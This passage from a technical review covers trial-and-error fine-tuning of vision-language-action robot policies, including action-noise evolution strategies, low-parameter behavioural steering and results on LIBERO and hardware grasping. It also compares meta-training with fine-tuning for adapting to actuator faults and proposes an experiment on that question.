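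### Perturbing movements instead of parameters

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, improved such a model by trial and error after ordinary training. Their model generates movements by flow matching. It draws random noise z and gradually transforms it into a short sequence of actions A by following

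dA/dt = π_θ(A, t, o, l), starting from A = z,

where o stands for the images and l for the instruction. Different noise produces different movements in the same scene, and some of them succeed while others fail. Yao and colleagues therefore try to make the successful movements more likely.

They add normally distributed noise ε to the planned actions τ, and the robot carries out τ̂ = τ + ε. The standard deviation of ε is also called σ, but here it measures a change to the movement. They do not perturb the network's parameters, because there are so many that the search would be very inefficient, and because a small change could grow into an unsafe movement as it passes through the network.

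Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dune*, give some support for avoiding parameter noise. For a score that changes linearly with d parameters, they compare the expected squared error of a gradient estimate from K perturbations with the squared length of the true gradient. The ratio is

(d + 1)/K.

With ten perturbations, the ratio of weights to perturbations is about 10 for 96 weights and 10 million for 100 million weights. In *Dune*'s tests on a vision-language-action model with 240 million parameters, two methods that perturbed the parameters never completed a task, while backpropagation reached an average success rate of 78%. *Dune*'s own method perturbs the network's internal signals and uses past estimates to reduce the noise. It reached 61% with 41% less memory than backpropagation, but took several times as long. All these methods learned from demonstrated actions, not from the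 robot's own successes and failures, so the tests provide little evidence about how many trials a robot would need.

### Where the score comes from

After each attempt, Yao and colleagues set J to 1 if the robot succeeded and to −1 if it failed. They then reduce the loss

L = average of J · ‖τ̂ − τ‖²,

treating τ̂ as fixed. Suppose the model planned to place the gripper at a height of 10 cm and the noise raised it to 11 cm. If the grasp succeeds, the update moves the plan towards 11 cm; if it fails, the update moves the plan away from 11 cm. The noise and the scores supply the direction in which to change the movement, and backpropagation, which ES-MAML avoids, works out which parameter changes would produce it.

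The paper calls the loss self-supervised because the model's own perturbed movements serve as its targets. The method also doesn't need a learned estimate of future reward, but it still depends on an outside judgement of success, which the simulator provides in the benchmark and a person or a detector has to provide on a real robot. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does not use success labels. It tests each proposed update against later camera images and adopts it only if those images support it.

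Yao and colleagues update only the action expert, the module that generates movements, and freeze the modules that process images, depth and language. They do not explain why, but freezing these modules reduces the memory needed for training and probably also protects what the model has learned about objects and instructions.

On a real robot, independent noise on successive actions would make the joints shake, so the robot follows a smooth polynomial curve fitted to the perturbed actions. Yao and colleagues argue that this smoothing does not invalidate their estimate, because the score is only used to weight the original noise.

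### Better grasping, after thousands of attempts

The simulated tests used LIBERO, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks in four groups of ten. Yao and colleagues first trained the model on human demonstrations and then let it practise each group of tasks with varying object positions:

| Task group | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Object | 97.8% | 99.6% |
| Goal | 95.8% | 98.0% |
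| Long | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Average | 94.8% | 97.2% |

The average failure rate fell by 46%, from 5.2% to 2.8%. π_RL, a reinforcement-learning method they cite for comparison, lowered the failure rate of a different, stronger model by 45%, from 3.1% to 1.7%. This fits their claim that the improvements are comparable, though a fair test would start both methods from the same model.

In the hardware test, a two-armed robot had to grasp a bowl. Its success rate rose from 32 in 100 attempts to 36 after 50 updates, 44 after 100 updates and 54 after 150. The first increase could easily be due to chance, but the total gain of 22 percentage points is about three times its standard error.

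This took far more trials than the Minitaur's adaptation. Each update used eight successful and two failed attempts, so 150 updates used 1,500. The robot had to make more attempts than that to collect enough successes. If it succeeded 32% to 54% of the time during practice, it needed about 15 to 25 attempts per update, or 2,200 to 3,750 in total. The method also needed a lot of computing power, with one H100, a powerful data-centre processor, for the robot and eight for the simulations.

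In these experiments, the robot became better at a task it had already learned from 300 demonstrations. The experiments did not involve faults, evasion attacks or new goals, so they do not show whether the method could restore performance after a disturbance.

### Giving a trained policy a new aim

In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) tried to make a VLA with seven billion parameters carry objects higher, which is closer to a task change. They froze the model, added an adapter with 8 to 384 trainable parameters, and searched for good values with CMA-ES or GRPO, a policy-gradient method.

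With 256 numbers, CMA-ES raised the carrying height by 120 mm and 135 mm on the two tasks used for training, and the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts. But on eight other tasks in the same setting, its success rate fell from 96% to 24%. GRPO raised the height less, by 85 mm and 44 mm, and success on the other tasks fell to 54%. Reducing the GRPO update to 60% of its size kept about half of the extra height and brought success on the other tasks back to 93%.

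CMA-ES tested 24 candidates per generation with ten runs each, so its 256 generations took 61,440 simulated runs, while GRPO took 12,800. A pretrained policy can learn a new preference without meta-training, and the search can be confined to a few hundred numbers. But this search was much too slow for a robot that needs to recover within 50 trials, and freezing most of the network did not protect the robot's other skills.

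### Pretraining, disturbances and practice at adapting

A good pretrained policy may not be a safe starting point for search. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) compares four types of controller for a four-legged robot, without search at run time. Controllers trained only on the healthy robot had survival rates between 57% and 70% with degraded actuators. Controllers trained on degraded actuators had a survival rate of 100% on the healthy robot. Training on disturbances can thus help even if the controller never practises adapting.

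Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested how much meta-training helps when the tasks are new. They trained policies on many video-game levels, games or robot-arm tasks, then fine-tuned them on unfamiliar ones. This worked at least as well as three meta-learning methods, including Reptile, and was simpler to train. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) also found ordinary fine-tuning more practical when the controller could learn from more demonstrations.

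These results weaken the case for meta-training on new tasks but do not settle whether it is worthwhile for faults. Fine-tuning on a new game level took two million time steps, whereas the Minitaur's 50 episodes took about 25,000. Mandi and colleagues distinguish their new tasks from variations of a familiar task, such as changed friction or running direction. They consider these variations easier to adapt to, and most of the disturbances in the earlier sections are of this kind.

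The one-gain plant can illustrate the separate effects of training on the damage and practising adaptation. The starting gain is 1 after healthy training, 1.2 for the best fixed gain and 2 after meta-training. To score at least −0.01 on the damaged plant, a controller needs six adaptation steps from a gain of 1, five from 1.2 and none from 2. At 20 episodes per step, that is 120, 100 and 0 episodes. In this example, training on the damage saves one step and practising adaptation saves the other five, but after meta-training a healthy machine swings until the controller adapts.

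None of the studies makes this comparison on a robot. Zhang used no meta-trained starting point, and Yao and colleagues included no disturbance. Song and colleagues gave the fixed Minitaur controller no trials of its own. Yu and colleagues found that practising less search in training lowered the final score, but they trained on disturbances in both cases.

Zhang suggests using the nine-trial benchmark to measure how much prior training adds, and it would suit this question well. For each body, an experimenter could prepare four sets of phases:

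- the original phases;
- phases tuned on the healthy body;
- phases tuned for the best average score over sampled actuator failures;
- phases meta-trained on the same failures, with nine practice trials for each.

The three tuned sets would receive the same number of simulated episodes. Every set would then get the same nine trials, with the same search method, on damage patterns not used in training. Including phases tuned on the healthy body is important because the original gaits are far from optimal, and gains from ordinary tuning would otherwise be attributed to meta-training. The gap between the meta-trained phases and those tuned for the best average would show what practising adaptation adds. Scores before the first trial and on the healthy body would show how much it lowers performance in those conditions.
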